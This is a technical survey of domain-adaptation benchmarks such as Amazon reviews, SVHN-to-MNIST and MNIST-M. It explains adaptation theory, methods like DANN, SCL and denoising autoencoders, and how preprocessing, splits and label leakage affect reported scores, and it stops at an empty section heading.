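# Domain-adaptation benchmarks: what Office, Amazon reviews, SVHN-to-MNIST and their successors measure about transfer under distribution shift

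## What a domain-adaptation benchmark tests

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. A company might train a spam filter on its current users' mail and then install it for a new user whose mail looks different. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) opens with this case and defines a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a rule that gives each input its label. Here the inputs are messages and the rule labels each one as spam or not. Unlabeled messages are easy to collect, but labeling them takes more work because someone has to read and mark each one.

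In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner receives labelled examples from a source domain but only unlabelled inputs from a target domain, and it must produce a classifier that makes few errors on the target. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) states this setting formally. In a benchmark, the source domain is the dataset whose labels the learner may use, and the target domain is the dataset on which researchers score it.

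### From datasets to a score

A domain-adaptation benchmark is a set of labelled datasets, called domains, that share the same classes. A researcher picks one domain as the source and another as the target, an ordered pair called a transfer task. The model trains on labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, then predicts a label for each target example in the test set. The researcher uses the target's labels only to measure the accuracy of these predictions, then repeats the process for the other pairs and reports the mean. The standard Amazon benchmark, for instance, has four domains (reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances), which make twelve ordered pairs.

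Whether an adaptation method works can depend on which dataset is the source and which is the target. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, adapted a digit classifier from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to MNIST (handwritten digits) and raised its accuracy. The same method failed in the opposite direction. Averaging results over tasks can hide this kind of failure.

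The target labels exist, but researchers agree not to train on them. They still have to choose the learning rate and when to stop training, and choosing by target accuracy (oracle selection) uses those labels indirectly.

### Reference points

An accuracy of 81% means little until one knows what the model would have scored without adaptation. The lower reference is the source-only model, trained on source labels with no use of target data. The upper one is the target-only model, trained on the target labels that the adapted model never gets. Dividing the gain from adaptation by the distance between the two gives the share of the gap closed:

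$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{adapted} - \text{source-only}}{\text{target-only} - \text{source-only}}$$

One of Ganin and Lempitsky's targets was MNIST-M, which they made by blending MNIST digits into patches of colour photographs. A source-only model trained on plain MNIST classified 57.5% of these images correctly, the adapted model 81.5% and the target-only model 98.9%, so adaptation closed 57.9% of the gap between the source-only and target-only models. When they adapted a model from computer-generated numbers to SVHN, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.5%, against 92.4% for the target-only model, which closed 66.1% of the gap. The second gain was less than four points and the first was 24, but the second closed a larger share because its gap was under six points wide. The share is useful, but readers also need the raw accuracies to interpret it.

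The target-only model is also not a true upper bound. Ganin and Lempitsky treat it as one on the assumption that target data are plentiful and the shift is considerable. With only a few dozen target labels and a huge, similar source dataset, the adapted model could easily outperform it.

Work on text usually counts errors instead. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, write $e(S,T)$ for the error of a method trained on source $S$ and tested on target $T$. From it they subtract $e_b(T,T)$, the in-domain error of a baseline trained and tested on the target:

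$$t(S,T) = e(S,T) - e_b(T,T)$$

This is the transfer loss, and lower is better. The baseline is a linear classifier on raw word features, so a method with better features can reduce its transfer loss by classifying sentiment better in every domain, even if it is no better at adapting from one domain to another. Glorot and colleagues separately report an in-domain ratio, which compares the method's own in-domain error with the baseline's.

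When they average over many tasks, they also replace the difference, the transfer loss, with a quotient, the transfer ratio $e(S,T)/e_b(T,T)$. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (2012) does the same, on the grounds that a few very hard tasks would dominate a mean of transfer losses. A given increase in error produces a higher ratio when the baseline error is low. If error rises from 5% to 10% on one task and from 20% to 25% on another, the transfer loss is five points for both, but the ratios are 2 and 1.25.

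### Three ways for data to shift

A dataset's joint distribution over inputs $x$ and labels $y$ factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule from input to label does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them, which keep the same labels.

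Label shift, also called target shift or prior probability shift, means that the proportions of the classes change while each class looks the same as before. For example, a model that infers diseases from symptoms faces label shift when one disease becomes more common in winter but each disease still causes the same symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in the labeling rule, so that the same input should get different labels in the two domains. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of news stories, which count as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is based.

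According to the textbook chapter, covariate and label shift can hold at once when the input fully determines the label. Most methods correct one specific kind of shift, but in real use the kind is often unknown, as Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) stress in *SKADA-Bench*, a benchmark of adaptation methods across images, text, tables and biomedical signals.

Even when the kind of shift is known, the textbook remedy can fail. For covariate shift, that remedy is to weight each source example by the ratio of its probability in the target to its probability in the source. This works only if every kind of target input had some chance of appearing in the source, because otherwise the weight would have to be infinite. For example, if the source contains only photographs and the target contains cartoons, the training set has no cartoons to reweight.

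### What the learner has already seen

On the Office benchmark of object photographs, Ganin and Lempitsky trained on the whole unlabelled target domain and then measured accuracy on that domain. This evaluation is transductive, meaning that the model is tested on the same examples it saw, without labels, during training. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026), Tran, Lahni and colleagues do the same with movie reviews and financial news. They describe this as standard practice and caution that their results do not measure performance on data unseen in training.

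Adapting and scoring on the same target examples is legitimate when the job is to label a fixed set, such as a completed archive of scans. It fits a spam filter less well, because the filter must label mail that arrives after it has been adapted. The alternative is to split the target data, adapt on one part and score on the other. Lalou and colleagues do this for most methods, holding out 20% of the target examples in each of several random splits. The held-out examples still come from the same target distribution that the model adapted to.

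Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, distinguish domain adaptation from domain generalization by whether the learner can see target data, which it can do only in adaptation. An adaptation score therefore measures how well a model copes with a change that somebody noticed and sampled beforehand, not how it would handle an unexpected one.

### The bound behind the methods

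Why should unlabelled target data help at all? Most of the field answers with a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. Fix a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Then for every classifier $h$ in the class, leaving out a correction for finite samples,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

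The target error is at most the source error, plus half a divergence between the two input distributions, plus the best joint error $\lambda$. $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach.

Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers, and its definition does not involve labels.

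The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the best joint error.

1. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on target inputs.
2. Swapping target inputs for source inputs changes that rate by at most half the divergence, by definition.
3. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

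Adding up gives the bound, with $\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$.

To estimate the divergence, researchers train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the usual proxy for the divergence is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues concede that their own estimate of this type is, strictly speaking, too low for the bound to stay valid. The bound is loose anyway. With apparel reviews as the target and books or DVDs as the source, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. Still, they found that more distant sources gave higher target error, as the theory predicts.

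The domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, builds that source-or-target classifier into training. Its network has three parts: a feature extractor that turns an input into a vector, a label predictor that predicts the class from that vector, and a domain classifier that predicts whether the input came from source or target. Half of each training batch is labelled source data and half is unlabelled target data. The label predictor learns from the source half and the domain classifier from both. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal by a negative number on its way back. As a result, the domain classifier gets better at telling the domains apart, while the extractor changes its features to make that harder. Ganin and Lempitsky raise the strength of the reversal gradually from 0 to 1,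 so that a noisy domain classifier does not disrupt early training. At test time only the extractor and the label predictor are used.

In terms of the bound, DANN pushes down the source error and the divergence together. It has no grip on $\lambda$, and *Cross-domain error minimization for unsupervised domain adaptation* (2021) cites findings that making features domain-invariant may enlarge the joint error. (Unequal class proportions are one way to get there, since matching the features overall then forces some examples in with the wrong class.)

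In experiments by Tran and colleagues, DANN helped one network and hurt another. They trained small classifiers on consumer reviews, on top of fixed pretrained networks, and tested them on financial news. With a small general-purpose network, DANN raised macro F1, an accuracy-like measure that weighs both classes equally, from 0.309 to 0.389. With FinBERT, which was already pretrained on financial text, it lowered macro F1 from 0.902 to 0.796. The test set had only 93 examples and these were single runs, so the first difference could be noise. The second is harder to attribute to noise, but it also needs a larger test set.

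### The term that needs target labels

Estimating the remaining term, $\lambda$, requires target labels, because one must know how well some classifier does on the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled target data to measure $\lambda$ would have no need to adapt. For Amazon reviews, they treat it as negligible because there is probably a single good sentiment classifier that gives positive words a positive weight whatever the product. That is a sensible judgement about English, but it rests on knowledge of the task rather than on the unlabelled data.

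Later bounds replace $\lambda$ with an explicit term for concept shift, the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. Chen and Xia show that this term is not well defined when one domain contains inputs that the other never produces, because there is no source rule for an input the source cannot generate. Their version compares the labels of nearby source and target inputs. It is well defined and they can estimate it, but they need target labels to diagnose a shift this way.

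A small example shows how much the missing term matters. Suppose the target domain consists of ten inputs, and a model adapted by any method labels each one positive or negative.

| Target input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | |
| Labelling A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − | 90% |
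| Labelling B | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | + | + | 10% |

Labelling B flips the sign of every label in labelling A. The ten inputs and the source data are the same under both, so training produces the same model. That model scores 90% if A is correct and 10% if B is correct.

Suppose the model's source error is 0.05 and half the divergence is also 0.05. Under A, the joint error $\lambda$ is at most 0.15, because the model's error is 0.05 on the source and 0.10 on the target. Under B, the target error is 0.90, so the bound requires $\lambda$ to be at least 0.80. Of the bound's three terms, only $\lambda$ differs between the two cases, and it is the only one the learner could not estimate.

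In general, a cleverer algorithm cannot get round this, and assuming covariate shift does not rule out labelling B. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs pairs of target labellings that no learner can tell apart. Any classifier's errors on the two labellings add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them. Covariate shift holds for both, because source and target inputs never coincide and a single rule can label the source one way and the target either way. A small divergence and a small joint error together guarantee success, but covariate shift cannot replace either one.

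The same paper gives two cases that bear on whether to adapt at all. The learner receives the same training data in both. In the first, a classifier trained on the source alone gets every target example wrong, and reweighting the source to resemble the target brings the error towards zero as the samples grow. In the second, the target labels are reversed, so the source-trained classifier approaches a perfect score and reweighting drives the error towards 100%.

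## Amazon product reviews

The Amazon reviews that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used come from the Multi-Domain Sentiment Dataset, which Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) introduced in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*. It holds more than 340,000 customer reviews from Amazon.com in 25 product types, each treated as a domain. Reviews don't need to be labelled by hand because customers rate each product from one to five stars, and high ratings are counted as positive and low ratings as negative.

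Vocabulary is the most obvious difference between the domains. In an example from Glorot and colleagues, reviewers call kitchen appliances "sturdy" or "malfunctioning" and DVDs "thrilling" or "hilarious". A classifier trained only on DVD reviews may never have seen "malfunctioning", and would then give the word no weight.

The full collection is very uneven. Music has 124,362 reviews, over a third of the total, while automotive products have 725. Blitzer and colleagues therefore made a smaller benchmark from four product types: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, plus several thousand used without labels. Most papers report only the twelve transfer tasks among these four.

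### From a review to a vector

Until about 2018, methods usually represented each review as a list of zeros and ones rather than as running text. The list has one position for every single word (unigram) and every pair of adjacent words (bigram) in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the term occurs in the review and 0 otherwise. This discards how often each term occurs, as well as word order except within bigrams such as "not good".

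Glorot and colleagues keep only the 5,000 most frequent terms, to save computing time, and split each domain into 1,600 training and 400 test reviews. Limiting the vocabulary lowers accuracy somewhat. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* reports that adding rarer terms kept improving transfer up to a vocabulary of about 30,000.

### One benchmark, several versions

Papers differ in how they treat three-star reviews. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders* counts three stars or fewer as negative, as does *Marginalizing Stacked Linear Denoising Autoencoders* (Chen, Weinberger and colleagues, 2015), a longer follow-up from the same group. *Simplified Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Miller, 2019) and *UDALM* (Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2021) describe the benchmark of Blitzer and colleagues as having four- and five-star reviews labeled positive, one-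 and two-star reviews labeled negative, and no three-star reviews.

If the four-domain benchmark contains no three-star reviews, both rules assign the same labels there. On the full data the labels would differ, because the first rule counts three-star reviews as negative. Neutral reviews can also form a third class. *Feature Adaptation of Pre-Trained Language Models across Languages and Domains* (2020) uses the standard benchmark and another Amazon set with 2,000 neutral reviews per domain. Accuracy over three classes is not comparable with accuracy over two.

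The splits vary as well. In notes preserved with a copy of the data on Hugging Face, the dataset's creators warn that the released positive and negative files are not necessarily the splits from their experiments, for which they drew reviews at random from all the files and ignored the file names. Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, also describe two releases, one with equal numbers of positive and negative unlabelled reviews and one with mostly positive ones, as on Amazon. Blitzer and colleagues used the balanced release. Ziser and Reichart chose the other because someone collecting unlabelled reviews could hardly balance them.

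| Work | Input | Unlabelled reviews per domain | Test reviews per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glorot and colleagues | 5,000 most frequent terms | 3,586 to 5,945 | 400 |
| Chen, Weinberger and colleagues | 5,000 most frequent terms | 3,586 to 5,945 | the unlabelled reviews themselves |
| Ziser and Reichart | terms that occur at least 10 times | 6,000 to 34,741 | 2,000 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | running text | 17,805 to 20,000 | 2,000 |

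Chen, Weinberger and colleagues train their features on the reviews they test on, so their evaluation is transductive, whereas Glorot and colleagues keep their test reviews separate from the unlabelled ones. At 83% accuracy, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±3.7 points with 400 test reviews and ±1.6 points with 2,000. Many published differences on single tasks are smaller than this sampling error.

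### Structural correspondence learning

Blitzer and colleagues used the benchmark to test structural correspondence learning (SCL), an earlier method that they extended to sentiment. SCL starts from pivots, which are terms such as "excellent" that occur often in both domains and carry the same sentiment in each. It uses the pivots that appear near an unfamiliar word to infer that word's meaning.

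1. Choose the pivots. Keep the terms that are frequent in both domains, then take those with the highest mutual information with the source labels, meaning the terms whose presence says most about whether a source review is positive.
2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier that looks at all the other terms in a review and predicts whether the pivot occurs. This needs no sentiment labels, so it can use unlabelled reviews from both domains.
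3. Put the classifiers' weight vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $W$ and factor it by singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. The first $k$ columns of $U$ form a matrix $\theta$, which captures the main patterns that the pivot classifiers share.
4. Describe each review $x$ by its original terms together with the $k$ new numbers $\theta^\top x$. Train the sentiment classifier on the source reviews in this form and apply it to the target.

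Suppose "thrilling" tends to occur with "excellent" in DVD reviews, and "sturdy" tends to occur with it in kitchen reviews. Both words get positive weights in the classifier that predicts "excellent", and $\theta$ maps them to similar directions. A sentiment classifier trained on DVD reviews learns to associate this direction with praise, so it can treat "sturdy" as positive even if the word never appeared in a labelled review.

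SCL has few settings. Ziser and Reichart used 1,000 pivots, found that 500 gave very similar results, and chose $k$ from 50, 100 and 150 by accuracy on held-out source reviews.

The weak point is the choice of pivots, which relies on source labels. Miller compared the 100 pivots chosen with books as the source to the 100 chosen with electronics and found only 26 in common. The book list included "pages" and "writing", which are of little use for camera reviews, and missed "never buy" and "not good", which would have been useful for any product.

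Miller also tested Ziser and Reichart's neural version of SCL with random frequent terms in place of the selected pivots. On the task from books to electronics, accuracy was 72.4% with random pivots and 74.4% with selected ones. Ziser and Reichart's classifier without adaptation scored 70.0%. Random pivots produced more than half the gain, so much of what SCL learns on this task must come from general patterns of which words occur together.

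### Filling in missing words

Glorot and colleagues dropped the pivots and trained a network to restore every missing term, using a model called a stacked denoising autoencoder.

1. Take a review's vector of zeros and ones and delete each term that is present with some fixed probability. The best value was usually 0.8, which leaves the network with about a fifth of the review.
2. An encoder turns what is left into a code of 5,000 numbers, and a decoder tries to reproduce the full original review from the code. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error.
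3. To add another layer, treat the codes as the new inputs, corrupt them with random noise and train a second autoencoder to clean them up. The four-domain benchmark needed one layer, and the full data benefited from three.
4. Train a linear classifier on the codes of the labelled source reviews and test it on the codes of target reviews.

A network that must predict from "sturdy" whether "excellent" was deleted has to learn that the two words tend to occur together. This is the same information SCL extracts, but for the whole vocabulary at once.

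On the benchmark, a linear classifier on raw terms had an average error rate of 24.3% when trained on one domain and tested on another. The rate was 21.3% for spectral feature alignment, a relative of SCL, and 16.7% for the autoencoder. The autoencoder had the lowest transfer loss on eleven of the twelve tasks. SCL was slightly better on the other, transfer from kitchen appliances to electronics.

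For each of the four targets, one source gave a negative transfer loss, meaning that a classifier trained on another product beat the baseline trained on the target's own labels. The gain comes from the classifier's features, since the baseline uses only raw terms.

Two details of the protocol somewhat favour the autoencoder. It was trained on unlabelled reviews from all four domains, while SCL uses only the source and the target. A version trained on only those two domains did worse but still beat the older methods. The autoencoder's settings were also chosen using in-domain validation error, averaged over all the domains because they share one feature extractor. That average therefore includes labels from the target domain. The labels affected only a few settings, but a strict protocol would not have used them.

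### The marginalized version

Training such an autoencoder took more than five hours on the small benchmark. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders* replaces the encoder and decoder with a single matrix $W$ that maps a corrupted review $\tilde{x}$ back to the original $x$. With $m$ corrupted copies of each of $n$ reviews, the best matrix minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2mn}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - W\tilde{x}_{i,j} \rVert^2$$

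This is ordinary least squares, so it has an exact solution. As $m$ grows without limit, the random deletions average out and only the deletion probability $p$ matters. Let $S_{\alpha\beta}$ be the number of reviews that contain both term $\alpha$ and term $\beta$. Leaving aside a constant term that the method never deletes, the solution is

$$W = \mathbb{E}[P]\,\mathbb{E}[Q]^{-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[P]_{\alpha\beta} = (1-p)\,S_{\alpha\beta}$$

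$$\mathbb{E}[Q]_{\alpha\beta} = (1-p)^2 S_{\alpha\beta} \ \text{ for } \alpha \neq \beta, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q]_{\alpha\alpha} = (1-p)\,S_{\alpha\alpha}$$

The factor is squared for off-diagonal entries because two different terms must both survive deletion. The method needs only one thing from the data, a table of how often terms occur together.

For example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "sturdy" and "excellent", each term occurs in ten reviews, eight of which contain both, and $p$ is 0.5. Then $\mathbb{E}[P]$ has 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it, and $\mathbb{E}[Q]$ has 5 and 2. The resulting mapping gives a review that contains only "sturdy" a value of 0.48 for "excellent". If only one review contained both terms, the value would be 0.05.

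The method then applies tanh to the output and repeats the process, usually for five layers. The sentiment classifier receives the outputs of every layer along with the original terms. Five layers took under two minutes and transferred slightly better than the slow autoencoder. Only $p$ and the number of layers need tuning, and both can be chosen by cross-validation on the labelled source reviews, without using target labels.

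### The same methods under equal conditions

Ziser and Reichart considered the published numbers hard to compare because preprocessing, splits and classifiers differed, so they ran the main methods themselves. They could not reproduce another published method, even after corresponding with its authors. Averaged over the twelve tasks, accuracy was 73.1% without adaptation, 74.3% with SCL and 75.9% with the marginalized autoencoder. Adding DANN on top of the autoencoder gave 76.1%.

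The paper's own neural SCL, which predicts the pivots through a hidden layer, reached 77.0%. A variant that uses pretrained word vectors, so that it treats "great" and "excellent" as near-synonyms, reached 78.1%.

Ziser and Reichart found the same ranking of the older methods, but smaller gains. Glorot and colleagues had measured an improvement of 7.6 points from their autoencoder, and the marginalized version was supposed to match it. Ziser and Reichart measured a gain of 2.8 points from the marginalized version. They trained it on unlabelled reviews from two domains instead of four, used the unbalanced release, kept a different vocabulary and tested on different reviews. Any of these changes could explain the smaller gain.

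Training details also affected the scores. When Miller re-ran the neural SCL with a newer optimizer and batches of 50 reviews instead of one, only to save time, its average rose from 77.1% to 78.1%, about as much as Ziser and Reichart had gained from word vectors. Miller's own method, which learns sentiment and pivot prediction together, scored 79.8%. Choosing its pivots with target labels, which a real user would not have, raised that score to 82.1%.

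### Features that transfer and still reveal the domain

DANN trains features from which a review's domain is hard to predict. Glorot and colleagues had checked their own features for this property and found the reverse. For each pair of domains, they computed the proxy A-distance, the classifier-based estimate of divergence described in the previous section, on both raw terms and autoencoder codes. The distance was higher on the codes, so the domains were easier to distinguish, yet sentiment transferred better. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders* reports the same surprising result.

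Glorot and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder was separating information about the product and sentiment into different features. To test this, they trained six classifiers to recognize domains and five to recognize sentiment, each of which had to rely on few features, and counted how often the two groups used the same ones. The overlap was much smaller with autoencoder codes than with raw terms. "Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation" offers a simpler explanation, that the new features describe the reviews better in general, which helps with any classification task, including recognizing the product.

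Neither explanation contradicts the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, because the bound limits the target error but does not predict it. Suppose the features have just two coordinates, one for sentiment and one for product type. A domain classifier that uses the second coordinate is always right, so the proxy A-distance is 2, its maximum. The true divergence is also 2, which makes the upper bound on the target error at least 1. This is uninformative, since an error rate can never exceed 1. Yet a sentiment classifier that uses only the first coordinate transfers perfectly.

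Domain invariance is therefore not necessary for transfer, and the flipped labels in the previous section showed that it is not sufficient either. A researcher who reports that a method brought the domains closer still has to show that target accuracy rose.

### Half negative, or one in twelve

Exactly half of the reviews in each benchmark domain are negative, a much larger share than in Amazon's full data. In the training portion of the full data, Glorot and colleagues count 8.33% negative reviews for music and 37.77% for software. For the four product types in the benchmark, the shares in the same data are 12.08% (books), 14.16% (DVDs), 20.96% (kitchen appliances) and 21.94% (electronics). Chen, Weinberger and colleagues split the data differently and get almost the same figures, including 37.72% for software.

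Glorot and colleagues also tested their methods on 22 product types from the full data, leaving out three very small ones. The table compares the methods' average transfer errors with those of a rule that labels every review positive. For the full data, that rule's error is the average share of negative reviews across the 22 types, assuming that test reviews have the same mix of positives and negatives as training reviews.

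| Classifier | Benchmark, 4 domains | Full data, 22 domains |
|---|---|---|
| Always "positive" | 50.0% | 18.9% |
| Linear, raw terms | 24.3% | 14.5% |
| Autoencoder, one layer | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Autoencoder, three layers | not reported | 10.9% |

Error rates are lower on the full data, but there is much less room to improve on the constant rule, which always predicts the same class. The one-layer autoencoder removes two thirds of that rule's errors on the benchmark and 39% on the full data. The class mix is not the only cause of this difference, because the product types and training sizes differ too. The autoencoder still outperforms raw terms on the larger and messier data, which is good evidence for the method. In *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders*, five layers of the faster version cut the average error over 380 tasks from 13.93% to 10.33%.

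The class mix can also change the measured gap between two methods. Ziser and Reichart broke down the difference between their two neural models by class. Over all twelve tasks, the variant with word vectors classified 427 more of the 12,000 positive test cases correctly than the other model and 178 fewer of the 12,000 negative ones, which is a lead of one point with equal classes. If the accuracy within each class stayed the same, the lead would grow to about three points with music's class mix, and the other model would lead on a target with more than about 71% negative reviews.

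Miller recommends that researchers phase out the benchmark because its classes are artificially balanced and because nobody could remove the three-star reviews from a real target without looking at the labels. Miller credits both objections to an anonymous reviewer, and both are fair. The balance also rules out label shift between domains, so the benchmark cannot show how a method handles it. A later Amazon dataset in the WILDS collection instead separates the reviews by reviewer.

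### Pretrained language models

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model pretrained to predict hidden words in English Wikipedia articles and books. Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned it on the labelled source reviews alone, and it averaged 89.9% on the twelve tasks. That is ten points above Miller's adapted model, so general pretraining had improved transfer more than a decade of methods designed for that purpose.

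Some adaptation methods still help. UDALM, by Karouzos and colleagues, first continues BERT's training on unlabelled target reviews, hiding 15% of the word pieces for the model to restore. It then fine-tunes the model on source labels while continuing the same word-restoration task on target reviews. Glorot and colleagues had similarly trained a network to restore deleted words. The extra pretraining alone raised average accuracy to 90.8%, and the full method raised it to 91.7%. UDALM beat the source-only model on all twelve tasks and made 18% fewer errors.

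Adversarial training in the style of DANN lowered accuracy on all twelve. It started from the model with extra pretraining and averaged 87.7%, about three points below that model. The researchers tried several strengths for the adversarial training and reported the best, and they tuned the other methods less. The approach does not always fail, since a published adversarial method for BERT, which they cite but did not run, scored 90.1%, though that is only 0.2 points above plain BERT.

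Two years after UDALM, *A Two-Stage Framework with Self-Supervised Distillation For Cross-Domain Text Classification* (2023) reported higher scores with a BERT of the same size. The table compares each paper's plain BERT with its adapted one on five of the tasks, to help assess whether the benchmark still separates good methods from one another.

| Task | Plain BERT, Karouzos and colleagues | UDALM | Plain BERT, *A Two-Stage Framework* | Two-stage method |
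|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books to DVDs | 89.51 | 90.97 | 90.57 | 91.01 |
| Books to electronics | 90.51 | 91.69 | 90.71 | 92.05 |
| Books to kitchen | 91.75 | 93.21 | 91.86 | 94.06 |
| DVDs to books | 90.26 | 91.00 | 91.10 | 91.76 |
| DVDs to electronics | 88.71 | 92.30 | 90.20 | 92.98 |
| Mean | 90.15 | 91.83 | 90.89 | 92.37 |

The newer method scores 0.54 points higher than UDALM, but its unadapted BERT baseline scores 0.74 points higher than UDALM's. UDALM therefore gains slightly more over its own baseline, 1.69 points against 1.48. The gain from adaptation appears on task after task, so the benchmark can still show that unlabelled target text helps. But two groups' versions of the same unadapted model differ by more than half a point, so the benchmark cannot rank adapted models that are only half a point apart.

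The reviews have been public since 2007, so the training data of later models pretrained on a large part of the web may include them and their star ratings. A high score would then be weak evidence of transfer from books to kitchen appliances.

Researchers still use the data, often for questions other than which adaptation method is best. *DAdEE* (2024) adapts versions of BERT that can stop at an intermediate layer to save computation, and includes the four product types in its tests. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) calls the dataset "legacy" but uses it because it makes comparison with earlier results easy. It trains on three domains and tests on the fourth, and also uses the 2,000 test reviews as the unlabelled data.

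*RoIt-XMASA* (2026) makes the problem harder by changing the language as well as the product. It extends a related multilingual dataset to Romanian and Italian, with 36,000 labelled and 202,141 unlabelled reviews, and finds that training on the unlabelled reviews still improves large language models.

Balanced test sets have also persisted. In November 2026, *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* tested sentiment classifiers built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, on reviews from another Amazon collection. The classifiers had been trained on other sentiment datasets, and the researchers fixed every prediction before checking whether it was right. But they had used the target labels to draw the sample of 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative reviews.

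## SVHN to MNIST and the other digit tasks

For images, datasets of digits have long been the cheap standard test that the Amazon reviews are for text. The usual source is SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of colour crops of house numbers from Google Street View. Each crop has the digit to recognize in its centre, often with neighbouring digits beside it. MNIST and USPS contain grey images of handwritten digits, and those in USPS come from postal envelopes. French, Mackiewicz and Fisher (2018), in *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation*, list these sizes:

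| Dataset | Image size | Colour | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 32 × 32 | yes | 73,257 | 26,032 |
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | no | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| USPS | 16 × 16 | no | 7,291 | 2,007 |

Ganin and Lempitsky added two artificial datasets. In MNIST-M, the blend of a digit $I^1$ and a photograph patch $I^2$ is their absolute difference at every pixel $(i,j)$ and colour channel $k$:

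$$I^{\text{out}}_{ijk} = \lvert I^1_{ijk} - I^2_{ijk} \rvert$$

The photograph is unchanged where the digit image is black (0) and becomes its negative where the digit image is white (1). People can still read the digits easily, but a network trained on MNIST has only seen uniform strokes on a uniform background. The other dataset consists of about 500,000 numbers drawn in Windows fonts, and serves as the source domain when SVHN is the target. Ganin and Lempitsky chose its variations in position, colour and blur by hand to imitate SVHN.

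These datasets all have the same ten classes, so researchers can pair them without editing the labels. General object datasets are harder to pair. When French and colleagues paired CIFAR-10 and STL, two sets of small photographs, they had to remove the frogs from one and the monkeys from the other. Digits also involve almost no concept shift, because a 7 has the same meaning on an envelope as on a door. In *Domain Separation Networks*, Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016) preferred digits and traffic signs to the Office photographs, partly because some Office images are mislabeled.

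SVHN to MNIST has been called well-posed but rather difficult. SVHN images vary widely in background, blur, contrast and scale, but little in digit shape. MNIST images have plain backgrounds, and their strokes vary in thickness and form.

### Preparing the images

A network usually needs all its inputs in one format, and papers use different ones. French and colleagues pad MNIST with a border of blank pixels to reach 32 × 32 and copy the grey values into three colour channels. *Domain Confusion with Self Ensembling for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2018) rescales the images to 32 × 32 instead, which makes each digit about 14% wider and taller. *Cycle Label-Consistent Networks for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang and Deng, 2022) converts all images to 28 × 28 in grey, which removes colour as a difference between the domains before adaptation begins. For tasks between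 MNIST and USPS, French and colleagues enlarge the USPS images to 28 × 28.

Papers also differ in how they scale pixel intensities. Ganin and Lempitsky subtract the mean, Bousmalis and colleagues also rescale the values to between −1 and 1, and Wang and colleagues use a range of 0 to 1. None of these steps reverses the contrast, so a dark digit on a light wall still differs from MNIST's white digits on black.

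French and colleagues adapt on the target's training images and use its test images only for scoring. *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization* (2025) instead lists 70,000 images for MNIST and 9,298 for USPS, the combined sizes of their training and test sets. Its evaluation therefore appears to be transductive, and its scores are not strictly comparable with those from held-out images.

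Copying results from paper to paper adds errors. The ADDA paper and French and colleagues both report that ADDA, a relative of DANN, has an accuracy of 90.1% from USPS to MNIST and 89.4% from MNIST to USPS. Wang and Deng swap these two numbers, and they also swap SVHN and USPS in their description of the datasets.

### Domain separation networks

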